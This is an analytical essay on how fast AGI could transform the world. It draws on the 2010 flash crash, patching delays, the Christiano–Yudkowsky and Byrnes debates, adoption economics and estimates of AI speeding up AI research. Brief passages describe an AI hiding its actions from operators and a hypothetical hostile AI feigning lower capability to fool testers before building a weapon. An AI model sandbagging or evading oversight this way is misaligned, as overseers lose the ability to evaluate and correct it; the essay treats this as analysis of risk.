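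An AGI would resemble the mussels in how fast it could multiply, at least while there were computers to run on. It could still resemble the figs if it lacked something it couldn't copy, such as skilled robots or legal permission to operate. The record of invasions is also biased towards success, because most introduced species never spread and a study of lags leaves them out.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

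Unlike these newcomers, trading programs can act faster than a person, and stock markets record their actions to the second or better. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

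The crash began in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices were already down because of the debt crisis in Europe, and buyers were scarce. These are the main events, in New York time:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
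| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast trading programs trade 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers stop E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon begins to rise |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares and funds collapse, then mostly recover |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the drop |

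The fund had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. At first, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second) bought many of the contracts. These firms rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon began to sell as well. The same contracts passed rapidly from one program to another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. It finished in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which the fund made partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

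The fast traders seem to have behaved much as they did on other days. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They found that the link between these traders' buying and price movements did not change during the crash. The traders who usually stand between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000, and trading the contracts faster did not bring in anyone who wanted to keep them.

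The crisis in individual shares shows what happens when people have to take over during a fast event. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading if prices moved too far. Their staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could follow only some of the shares. Others left the market. With so few buyers and sellers left, some orders met "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expects to trade at, and some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000.

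Most of the damage was brief. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. investors traded about two billion shares, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 stocks and funds, were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges and the industry's regulator met after the market closed and cancelled those trades. The main indices closed about 3% lower than the day before.

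A market worth trillions of dollars fell into disorder in under five minutes and largely recovered within half an hour. The crash was still slow compared with the trading programs, which can react in milliseconds. This may be partly because the fund's program based the size of its sales on the previous minute of trading.

The crash is also a poor guide to how far an AGI might move the world. The companies were worth the same at 2:45 as at 2:30, so share prices had an obvious level to return to. If an AGI changed what companies could do, prices would have no such level.

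### Price jumps too fast for people

Much faster crashes are common in single shares. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% that took less than 1.5 seconds. Each move had to include at least ten consecutive price changes in the same direction. They found 18,520 such moves, or at least 12 per trading day. They published a revised version in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

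About ten times as many jumps lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000, and some took only 25. The pattern of jump sizes also changed near the limit of human reaction time, at about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate, and an ordinary person needs about a second to notice something and act on it. Johnson and colleagues conclude that below these limits, people can no longer take part in the market and machines trade with each other.

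They explain the jumps with a model in which each trader follows simple rules based on recent price movements. A program that must act within milliseconds can consider only a few movements, which limits the number of possible rules. If it uses the last m movements, there are 2^(m+1) rules. For m = 3 there are 16, so 1,000 traders would be crowded at about 60 to a rule, and those sharing a rule would buy or sell at the same moment. For m = 10 there are 2,048 rules, and most trades cancel out. With ten times as many traders, price swings are ten times as large if the traders are crowded, but only about three times as large if they are not. Copies of one AI model could crowd in the same way if they all drew the same conclusion from the same news.

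Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, found a more ordinary cause for most of these jumps. They studied 5,140 of them from four especially turbulent months. The average jump lasted 413 milliseconds and moved the price by 2.45%. They trace 68% to a type of order that lets a trader sweep through one exchange's list of offers without searching other exchanges for a better price. American rules require such a trader to respect only the best price on each exchange, so a large order can push the price a long way on one exchange while better offers go unused elsewhere. On this account, regulators caused most of the jumps by accident, and the trading programs only made them fast.

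Later data also weaken the idea of a separate machine world, because they point to a cause of price jumps that doesn't depend on whether a person or a program is trading. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded shares in each year and counted 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 jumps came from American Airlines shares on one frantic day. The biggest jumps tended to follow very little trading, and the difference between the best buying and selling prices widened before a jump began. They infer that prices jump when traders cancel orders and leave gaps in the list of waiting orders, so that the next order moves the price a long way.

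Prices often did not bounce back. Henrichs and colleagues found that after most jumps, the price at first stayed where the jump had left it. Within the next 50 to 100 trades, it became clear whether the price would recover almost fully or only in part. So a market can move and find a new level before anyone has read the first alert. It is much less certain whether fast machines cause such moves.

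### How a trading halt gives people time

A trading halt makes every participant wait for the same length of time. A program that reacts in 25 milliseconds could normally complete 200 rounds of trading in five seconds, but it could complete none during the E-mini's five-second halt. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. An auction then set a single price at which trading resumed.

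Five seconds is long enough for a person to notice a problem and perhaps cancel an order, but far too short to find out why a market is falling. The pause probably helped mainly by breaking the loop between volume and selling, and by giving buyers' orders time to collect. Later rules give people longer to think. After the crash, the SEC and the exchanges worked out new pauses for single shares whose prices move too far. A separate rule stops the whole American stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. It was triggered four times in March 2020, according to the exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Investors were selling because of the pandemic, and the halts couldn't remove that reason, so prices kept falling over the following days.

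A halt also has to cover the whole system. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, so one computer could stop it. Shares traded on many exchanges, and each firm decided for itself when to pause. Each firm that paused left fewer buyers for those still trading, so safeguards that were sensible for each firm made the fall worse.

Some failures do their damage before anyone stops them. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital mistakenly sent a large number of orders to the New York Stock Exchange. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) reports that the orders disturbed the prices of nearly 150 stocks and that the firm lost about $440 million. The episode lasted about 45 minutes, so the firm lost around $10 million a minute. A firm that trades at the wrong prices doesn't recover its losses when prices return to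 normal.

The CFTC argued that regulators had to reconsider any safeguard that relied on human judgement and speed. It asked for comments on controls that work before an order reaches the market, such as a maximum order size or a limit on how many messages a program can send. People set these limits in advance, and a computer applies them in milliseconds. The weakness is that people have to guess what might go wrong. In 2010 the fund's order broke no such limit, and it was dangerous only because of the state of the market that afternoon.

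### How fast people attack and repair software

Software has no exchange that can stop everyone at once. When a flaw becomes public, attackers are often much faster to use it than owners are to repair it. The security company VulnCheck counted 432 flaws with first evidence of attacks in the first half of 2025. For 32% of them, attacks had begun by the day the flaw was publicly listed. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, over the year, organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it covered in devices that connect their networks to the internet. The median repair took 32 days.

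The comparison exaggerates how fast attackers usually are, because VulnCheck counted only flaws that somebody attacked, and most published flaws are never attacked. Where the attack came before the listing, the attacker had found the flaw first. The figures also predate the AI models of 2026, which can help attackers or defenders, so the times may be quite different now.

The slow repairs are still informative because the repair itself is digital, and a computer can download and install a correction within minutes. Organisations spend the rest of the month learning that the flaw exists, finding every affected machine, testing that the correction breaks nothing and waiting for a time when the system can go offline. As Amdahl's law implies, an AI that wrote the correction instantly would shorten the total time very little. Letting an AI test and install corrections without waiting for approval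 could save far more time, but a faulty correction would then spread just as fast.

Stock markets recover faster than this because exchanges can see every order, stop all trading in seconds and cancel the worst trades the same evening. Regulators and exchanges had agreed on most of those powers before the crash. Nobody can halt the world's software or undo the theft of a file. The cases support a fast version of premise 3 for digital actions. Machines can upset a system within minutes, and it can settle again within minutes if the rules for settling it already exist. Recovery takes weeks if people still have to work out the rules or repair each machine separately.

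## Will weaker AI systems use up the opportunities first?

An AGI can take only the opportunities that are still open when it arrives. People already use weaker AI systems to take some of them, and each improvement in those systems lets people take a few more. If this goes on long enough, the world will have adjusted to nearly general AI before anyone builds AGI. Premise 1, that the world is out of equilibrium for a new AGI, would then be mostly false by the time one arrived.

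Christiano has argued for this since 2018. His case has five steps:

1. Before anyone can build a very powerful AI, someone can build a slightly worse one more easily.
2. The slightly worse AI is almost as useful.
3. Because it is so useful, someone pays to build it as soon as they can.
4. Its owners take the opportunities within its reach, and everyone else adapts.
5. The very powerful AI then finds only the small gap that has opened since the last system.

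The main reason to expect the weaker system to come first is that investors would profit from funding it. The more valuable an ability is, the more likely it is that somebody paid for an earlier version. Christiano argues that if a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody could almost certainly have raised $5 billion six months earlier for an AI that only transformed the world, and made enormous profits in those six months.

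Christiano calls the untaken opportunities "free energy". In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he suggests that well-behaved AIs could make a rogue AI less dangerous by using up the free energy it would need to grow explosively. For example, a poorly protected data centre is free energy for an AI that can break into it. If weaker AIs have already fixed its security and customers have bid up the rent on its chips, a newcomer can't steal the chips or afford to rent many of them. Christiano accepts that people may still respond badly to gradual change, and may not agree that AI is dangerous until the danger is already serious.

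Christiano's historical evidence is that most technologies improve gradually. The examples in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten summary of the dispute, include ships, computers and chess programs. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AlphaGo also improved suddenly on earlier Go programs, but he attributes that to a large company entering a field where individual programmers had set the pace. He thinks such leaps are much less likely in an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

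### Precursors that exist but change little

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse system will come first, but denies that it will be almost as useful. He argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. He knows of no cryptocurrency that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. The first AlphaFold could not replace other ways of finding a protein's shape, but AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start doing so.

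In a nuclear chain reaction, a small difference in design can produce a huge difference in results. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations, whereas if each is 1.001 times as large, it grows about 22,000-fold.

The threshold can also come from an AI's circumstances rather than its abilities. An AI might want to do something its operators would stop. If it can hide 95% of what it does, they will probably still catch it, so it has reason to behave. That reason disappears once it can hide everything, so its behaviour can change suddenly even if its ability to hide has improved smoothly.

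Whether such thresholds matter depends on how the gap is divided. Suppose a gap of 100 units consists of 1,000 all-or-nothing opportunities worth 0.1 units each, and each needs a slightly different level of ability. An improvement that unlocks 20 of them adds only two units. But if a single opportunity is worth 60 units, a slight improvement can add all 60 at once. Claude failed on the Riemann hypothesis in August and succeeded in November, but that threshold was small because one theorem is a small part of mathematics. Yudkowsky's argument requires an enormous opportunity that every weaker system misses. His candidate is machinery built at the molecular scale, and nobody knows whether it would be such an opportunity.

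Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. The second took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, and the same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. The post calls this comparison very forced, but it illustrates the worry that a chimpanzee-level AI could not double world output, so there would be no economic warning before a far more capable AI arrived.

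Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, not for building technology, so a small change that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for millions of years. The post compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit would have had salespeople from the start, and its sales would have grown more steadily. AI companies care about usefulness, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early.

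Yudkowsky answers that brains shaped by chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear power stations, so a modest change in design can open many fields at once. Christiano's reply explains why AI companies would look for such a change sooner than evolution did, but it doesn't show that the change comes in small pieces. Still, the human case is one event in one lineage, and evolution and AI companies work very differently. The post's author came to think the comparison deserves little weight, which seems right.

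### Opportunities that nobody may take

Yudkowsky also argues that even if weaker AI were very useful, governments and companies might not let anyone use it. He has said, apparently seriously, that self-driving cars may still not be on general sale when AI ends the world, because carmakers need official approval to sell them and an AI would not need approval to destroy the world. A flawless translation program would also leave most barriers to trade or migration in place, since few of them are about language.

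Christiano points to the many things people could still build, such as factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines. Some countries may forbid them, but he doubts that every country would. Yudkowsky thinks governments copy each other's mistakes surprisingly closely; for example, every rich country rejects open borders.

Weaker AIs might also hold back on purpose. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical hostile AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon. Its best plan is to spend a year seeming less capable than it is. During that year it would leave profitable work undone, so the economy would change less than the AI's real ability would allow. This scenario requires an AI that already has long-term plans and can fool the people testing it.

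### A new kind of AI with no useful precursors

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a different reason for thinking the precursors will be too weak to matter. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that superintelligence will come from a new kind of AI that learns as the brain does, and that language models will never become superintelligent. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units. Its design stayed essentially the same while people went from making stone tools to running companies and building rockets. He infers that there is a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet.

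Language models get most of their ability from imitating human writing. Byrnes thinks this makes them useful early but leaves no clear way to take them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. For years, language models would be better at everything it could do. Its developers would have done nearly all of the work by the time it impressed anyone.

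He therefore expects the new kind of AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run. He thinks one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system, though developers would probably use several faster chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Training would cost so little that they would not need to sell early versions to pay for computers, and their engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by preparing a product for customers. If nobody sells or uses the weaker versions, the world has no chance to adapt to them.

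Byrnes also doubts that weaker AIs could use up the free energy even if people deployed them, because what counts as free energy depends on the ability of whoever is trying to exploit it. A superintelligence may be able to make a fortune in a market where a person or a mediocre AI could make nothing. So if mediocre AGIs spent five years taking everything within their reach, a much more capable successor would find a new supply. He argues that dividing the rise in ability into three or five stages would not help enough, because at least one stage would still be a huge jump. By the same logic, a few hundred small stages might be enough, and his underlying disagreement with Christiano is over whether progress could be that gradual.

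The most detailed criticism in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* is that the new kind of AI would have weaker versions too. Developers could make these useful sooner by combining them with language models or training them on human writing. The weaker versions would also appear first on big clusters of chips, where extra computing power can make up for inefficient methods. The critic expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train an AI that automates big parts of AI research. A simple core doesn't guarantee fast progress either. The critic estimates that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but it took years of research to make them this good.

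Go gives some idea of how wide the range of human ability is. The same critic estimates that AlphaZero's method would need 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best human's. A developer with a large budget could cross that range quickly, but there would be many levels of ability in between.

Another commenter argues that evolution builds brains through small changes that each have to be useful. If the brain's method contains 20 ideas, an AI with five of them should already be useful, and finding the other 15 could take a long time. A third replies that people who copy a finished steam engine part by part may have a machine that does nothing until they add the last part. Either could be right, and it is hard to tell which while nobody knows how the cortex works.

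The events of 2026 count against part of Byrnes's case. He expected language models to remain research tools, like programming software and search engines, and not to become autonomous researchers. In October, most of OpenAI's new mathematical results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that money and effort might not solve, and a mathematician working with Claude has now proved it. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI, so language models may stall in other fields, but in mathematics they have gone beyond existing human knowledge. A different kind of AI could still overtake them, though it would arrive in a world with much stronger language models than Byrnes had in mind.

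### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both pictures in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that improving AI methods, developing useful products and changing how people work each happen at their own pace, and that the last depends on how quickly people and organisations can learn. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly.

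One of their examples is a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. After a failure like this, hospitals have good reason to adopt the next program slowly. On this view, Christiano is wrong to expect weaker AI to take its opportunities soon after it becomes able to.

Slow adoption of weaker AI makes the world calmer before AGI but leaves more for an AGI to do. The adjustment model from the second section shows how much more. Suppose weaker AI opens up 10 units of possible change a year for ten years, and people close the gap between possible and actual change with an adjustment time of T. Then an AGI arrives that adds no new possibilities but can act for itself, with an adjustment time of six months.

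| T for people | Gap left after ten years | Change in the tenth year | Change in the year after the AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 years | 63 | 6 | 55 |
| 30 years | 85 | 3 | 74 |

In the first row, which is close to Christiano's picture, the AGI's arrival makes no visible difference. In the last row, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's, people see very little happen for a decade, and then the pace of change rises 27-fold. So slow adoption alone doesn't show that a takeoff would be slow.

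The table assumes that nothing that slowed people down will slow the AGI, which Narayanan and Kapoor would deny. If hospitals are slow because they need to see how a treatment works in real patients, an AGI has to wait for those results too. Much of the gap also consists of changes inside existing organisations, and the people who run them have to agree to those changes. If the AGI can act freely on only a fifth of the gap, and people keep closing the rest at their usual pace, then with a T of 30 years the world changes by about 17 units in the year after the AGI arrives. That is still about six times the pace of the year before.

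Whether an opportunity needs anyone's permission therefore matters. A company has to agree before an AI can reorganise its accounts department, but it can't stop a new competitor from running its own accounts with AI from the first day. A criminal can exploit a flaw in a computer system without anyone's approval, but the system's owner must approve a repair, and as the previous section described, that often takes weeks.

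Well-behaved AIs won't use up all the free energy, because they will take the opportunities their owners want taken, such as cheap chips and mispriced shares, and leave the ones that are illegal or cruel. Byrnes gives the example of extorting people with the threat of a biological weapon, which is an opportunity only for an AI that doesn't care about human welfare. A good AI could reduce that opportunity by helping to build defences, but only if people trusted it with the work and paid for it. They might refuse to give any AI access to the control systems of nuclear weapons, for instance, and the flaws in those systems would remain.

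### What the economy shows in late 2026

American companies are spending heavily on AI, but so far this has changed the economy only slightly. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the United States without the data-centre boom. He found that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imported equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. In *What If?*, he warns that this model tends to produce small responses and can understate real ones. But even three times his estimate for data centres would be less than 1% of GDP.

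Furman's estimate measures the economic effect of building data centres but leaves out what people achieve by using them, so we can learn very little from it about whether weaker AI is taking the opportunities. Productivity is more relevant. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before, which is at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the past two years. At that rate, output per hour doubles in about 33 years. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

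Some of the recent growth in output per hour may come from companies working their existing staff and machines harder, rather than from technology. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a measure of productivity that adjusts for this effect and for investment in equipment. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. One year of such data is noisy, and the figures predate the strongest models of 2026.

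Low adoption is part of the explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI use is growing rapidly among consumers and companies, but that most companies use it lightly or not at all. They found small and mixed effects on jobs, and they attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes that were at work before generative AI spread. They did most of their analysis in June, so it too doesn't cover the models released since.

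Investment has come closer to Christiano's forecast. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and on computer hardware research at about $100 billion, and expected spending to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. He also expected AI companies to earn trillions and bid up the prices of what they needed. Yudkowsky said his own view all but ruled this out. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about $1.3 trillion a year. That is a larger share of the economy than the railway, motorway and telecommunications booms took. Carollo and colleagues report that prices have risen for memory chips and other things data centres need.

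This is only a partial success for Christiano. His figures were for research, while the projection is mostly for buildings and equipment, and much of that money has not been spent yet. AI companies also do not earn trillions, and investors can be wrong about a technology, as many were about railways. If weaker AIs keep the chips busy and expensive, that free energy has already been used, but if a new kind of AI needs very little computing, the chips are an overhang that could run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs, as Byrnes expects.

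AI companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. OpenAI, for example, used an internal model to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The rest of the world can adapt only to what it can use or at least knows about. How much this delay matters depends on how fast AI's abilities are rising. If AI opens up 10 units of possible change a year, keeping a model private for three months holds back 2.5 units, which is minor compared with years of slow adoption. If it opens up 100 units a year, the same three months hold back 25.

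### What would separate the views

Slow productivity growth is consistent with all four views. Christiano expects the great acceleration only shortly before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, so it could still be ahead. Yudkowsky and Byrnes never expected much growth before that point, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect growth to take decades. Their predictions about what happens next differ more clearly.

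| View | Expected before AGI transforms the world | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Growth rises well above anything in modern history | An AI able to take over the world appears while growth is still about 3% |
| Yudkowsky | Impressive products, with little effect on total output | World output grows by 10% in a year because of AI |
| Byrnes | Language models level off and a better kind of AI stays obscure | Language models found and run large companies without human help |
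| Narayanan and Kapoor | Ability rises quickly and use spreads slowly | AI transforms hospitals, courts or construction within a few years |

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing on a test of their views: whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before an AI catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely, and Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve. Yudkowsky added that such growth would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true, provided it clearly came from AI and was not a rebound from a recession. It hasn't happened yet, but another ordinary year is only weak evidence against Christiano, while a year of 10% growth would be strong evidence for him.

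AI companies' revenue gives an earlier but more disputed signal. In 2023 one defender of the gradual view proposed treating the sudden view as six equal bets on how much general AI systems will earn each year before takeoff, one for each tenfold range between $10 million and $10 trillion. Each time revenue grows past one of these ranges without a takeoff, that bet is lost. Under the gradual view, revenue should pass all six. Carollo and colleagues say that the companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. That output is worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so AI revenue has surely passed $10 billion. At least three of the six bets have therefore been lost, which should at least double the odds in favour of the gradual view.

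A believer in the sudden view objected that it doesn't predict this revenue, just as conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly a radioactive element decays. Today's AI, they argued, could earn as much as the internet does and still be unrelated to the kind that takes over. The objection is fair while AI is a modest part of the economy. It would fail if today's kind of AI earned tens of trillions of dollars, because AI would then have transformed the world before the sudden arrival.

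A more direct test would give each new model the same set of old opportunities and measure how many the previous models had left. A company could ask every new model to search the same million lines of its software for serious flaws, and repair whatever each one found. If the models found 40, 12, 5 and 2 new flaws in turn, the weaker systems would be using up the opportunities, as Christiano expects. If they found 40, 45, 60 and 300, each model would be finding more new flaws than the company had repaired after the previous model's search. The company would also have to record how long the repairs took, because attackers can exploit a known flaw until it is fixed.

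## How does AI speeding up AI research change the estimate?

In the adjustment model, what AI makes possible either stayed fixed, so that change slowed as the world closed the gap, or grew at a steady rate. If AI speeds up AI research, it can grow by more every year. Suppose people adjust slowly, with a T of 10 years, and the gap starts at zero. AI then opens up 10 units of possible change in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. The world changes by 0.5, 1.9 and 4.6 units in those years, so change speeds up, but the gap still widens to 63 units.

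This would weaken Christiano's case that weaker AI will use up the opportunities first, because people would have less and less time to use each system before a better one arrived. Whether it happens depends on whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. Bostrom put the question as a formula in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty

While humans supply the research effort, it grows only as fast as companies can hire people and buy computers. Once AI supplies most of it, each improvement in AI adds to the effort behind the next one. AI's ability would then grow exponentially if further improvements stayed equally difficult, but only by the same amount each year if their difficulty rose in step with the effort.

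### When the loop speeds up

Davidson turned this into a condition that researchers can try to measure. Software efficiency is how much ability a company gets out of a given amount of computing, so if it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles once. If r is above one, progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips, which Davidson calls a software intelligence explosion. If r is below one, progress slows down.

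Suppose 1,000 AI researchers on a fixed number of chips take 12 months to double software efficiency. Each further doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the one before if r is 2, and four times as much if r is 0.5.

| Round | AI researchers | Researcher-months needed, r = 2 | Time, r = 2 | Researcher-months needed, r = 0.5 | Time, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 12 months | 12,000 | 12 months |
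| 2 | 2,000 | 17,000 | 8.5 months | 48,000 | 24 months |
| 3 | 4,000 | 24,000 | 6 months | 192,000 | 48 months |

Three doublings take a little over two years in the first case and seven years in the second. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r at 2, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 41 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point as the easy improvements ran out.

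Values of r close to one make much less difference. An r of 1.2 shortens each round by 11%, and 0.8 lengthens it by 19%. In 2025 Davidson and his Forethought colleague Tom Houlden used 1.2 as their central estimate, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range runs from a loop that soon dies away to one faster than the first case in the table.

The estimates are this imprecise partly because nobody can observe software efficiency directly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. It adds that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, or from a few methods that help far more in large training runs than in small ones.

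Methods of that second kind can overestimate r. In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. With its 2025 training methods, the company would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods seem about three times as efficient. But part of that gain came from the larger training run, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep making its runs larger. Tested at the 2025 scale, the new methods might be only 2.5 times as efficient.

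Davidson concludes that the correction is small and probably doesn't slow the loop much. But even a small correction matters when r is close to one. If research input had grown 2.8-fold over the same year, r would fall from 1.07 to 0.89. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the figures needed to work out how large the correction is.

### Training runs and experiments

The table assumes that twice as many AI researchers finish the same work in half the time. AI research also includes experiments, which test ideas, and training runs, which turn the successful ideas into a new model. A fast AI shortens the coding and analysis but still has to wait while the chips run the experiments and training. Suppose a 12-month round consists of eight months of coding and analysis and four months of experiments and training. An AI that works ten times as fast as people finishes the round in 4.8 months,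 and one that works 100 times as fast finishes in 4.1.

If those four months never shrank, the three rounds with r at 2 would take 12, 9.7 and 8 months, and no later round could take less than four months. This would stop the loop from speeding up indefinitely, but software efficiency could still grow eightfold in a year. A company could also shorten the four months. Better methods reach a given level of ability with less computing, so the company could use some of its gains to train models faster instead of making them better.

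How much computing holds the loop back depends on how well extra thought can replace it. A researcher with few chips can choose experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models or find mistakes before a run starts. Economists often describe this kind of replacement with the formula

progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

in which a lower ρ means that labour is a worse substitute for computing. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the square root of labour times computing. The table shows how much faster research goes if labour increases and computing stays the same.

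| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Estimates from other industries often put ρ well below zero. Davidson argued in 2025 that these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. If ρ were −0.4, an unlimited number of brilliant and extremely fast researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold, which he found hard to believe. He preferred values between −0.2 and zero, which imply that computing power would limit the loop only after AI had improved a great deal.

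In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing in AI research, using data on four leading AI companies. When they counted all research computing alike, the two were good substitutes. When they assumed that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are useful, the same data implied that labour could hardly replace computing at all. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. There is reason to doubt this, because some methods help mainly at large scale.

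Early results can't settle which value of ρ is right. In the table, ten times the labour gives speed-ups between 1.8 and 3.2 across the four values, which are hard to tell apart with noisy data. The speed-ups would differ much more with 100 times the labour, but by then the loop would already be well under way.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that a company can make a lot of progress without much larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan's co-founder Sam McCandlish infers that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research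 on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because a company may run thousands of experiments to find the methods for one modest training run.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

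The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. This is either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other companies fit their models more closely to the tests.

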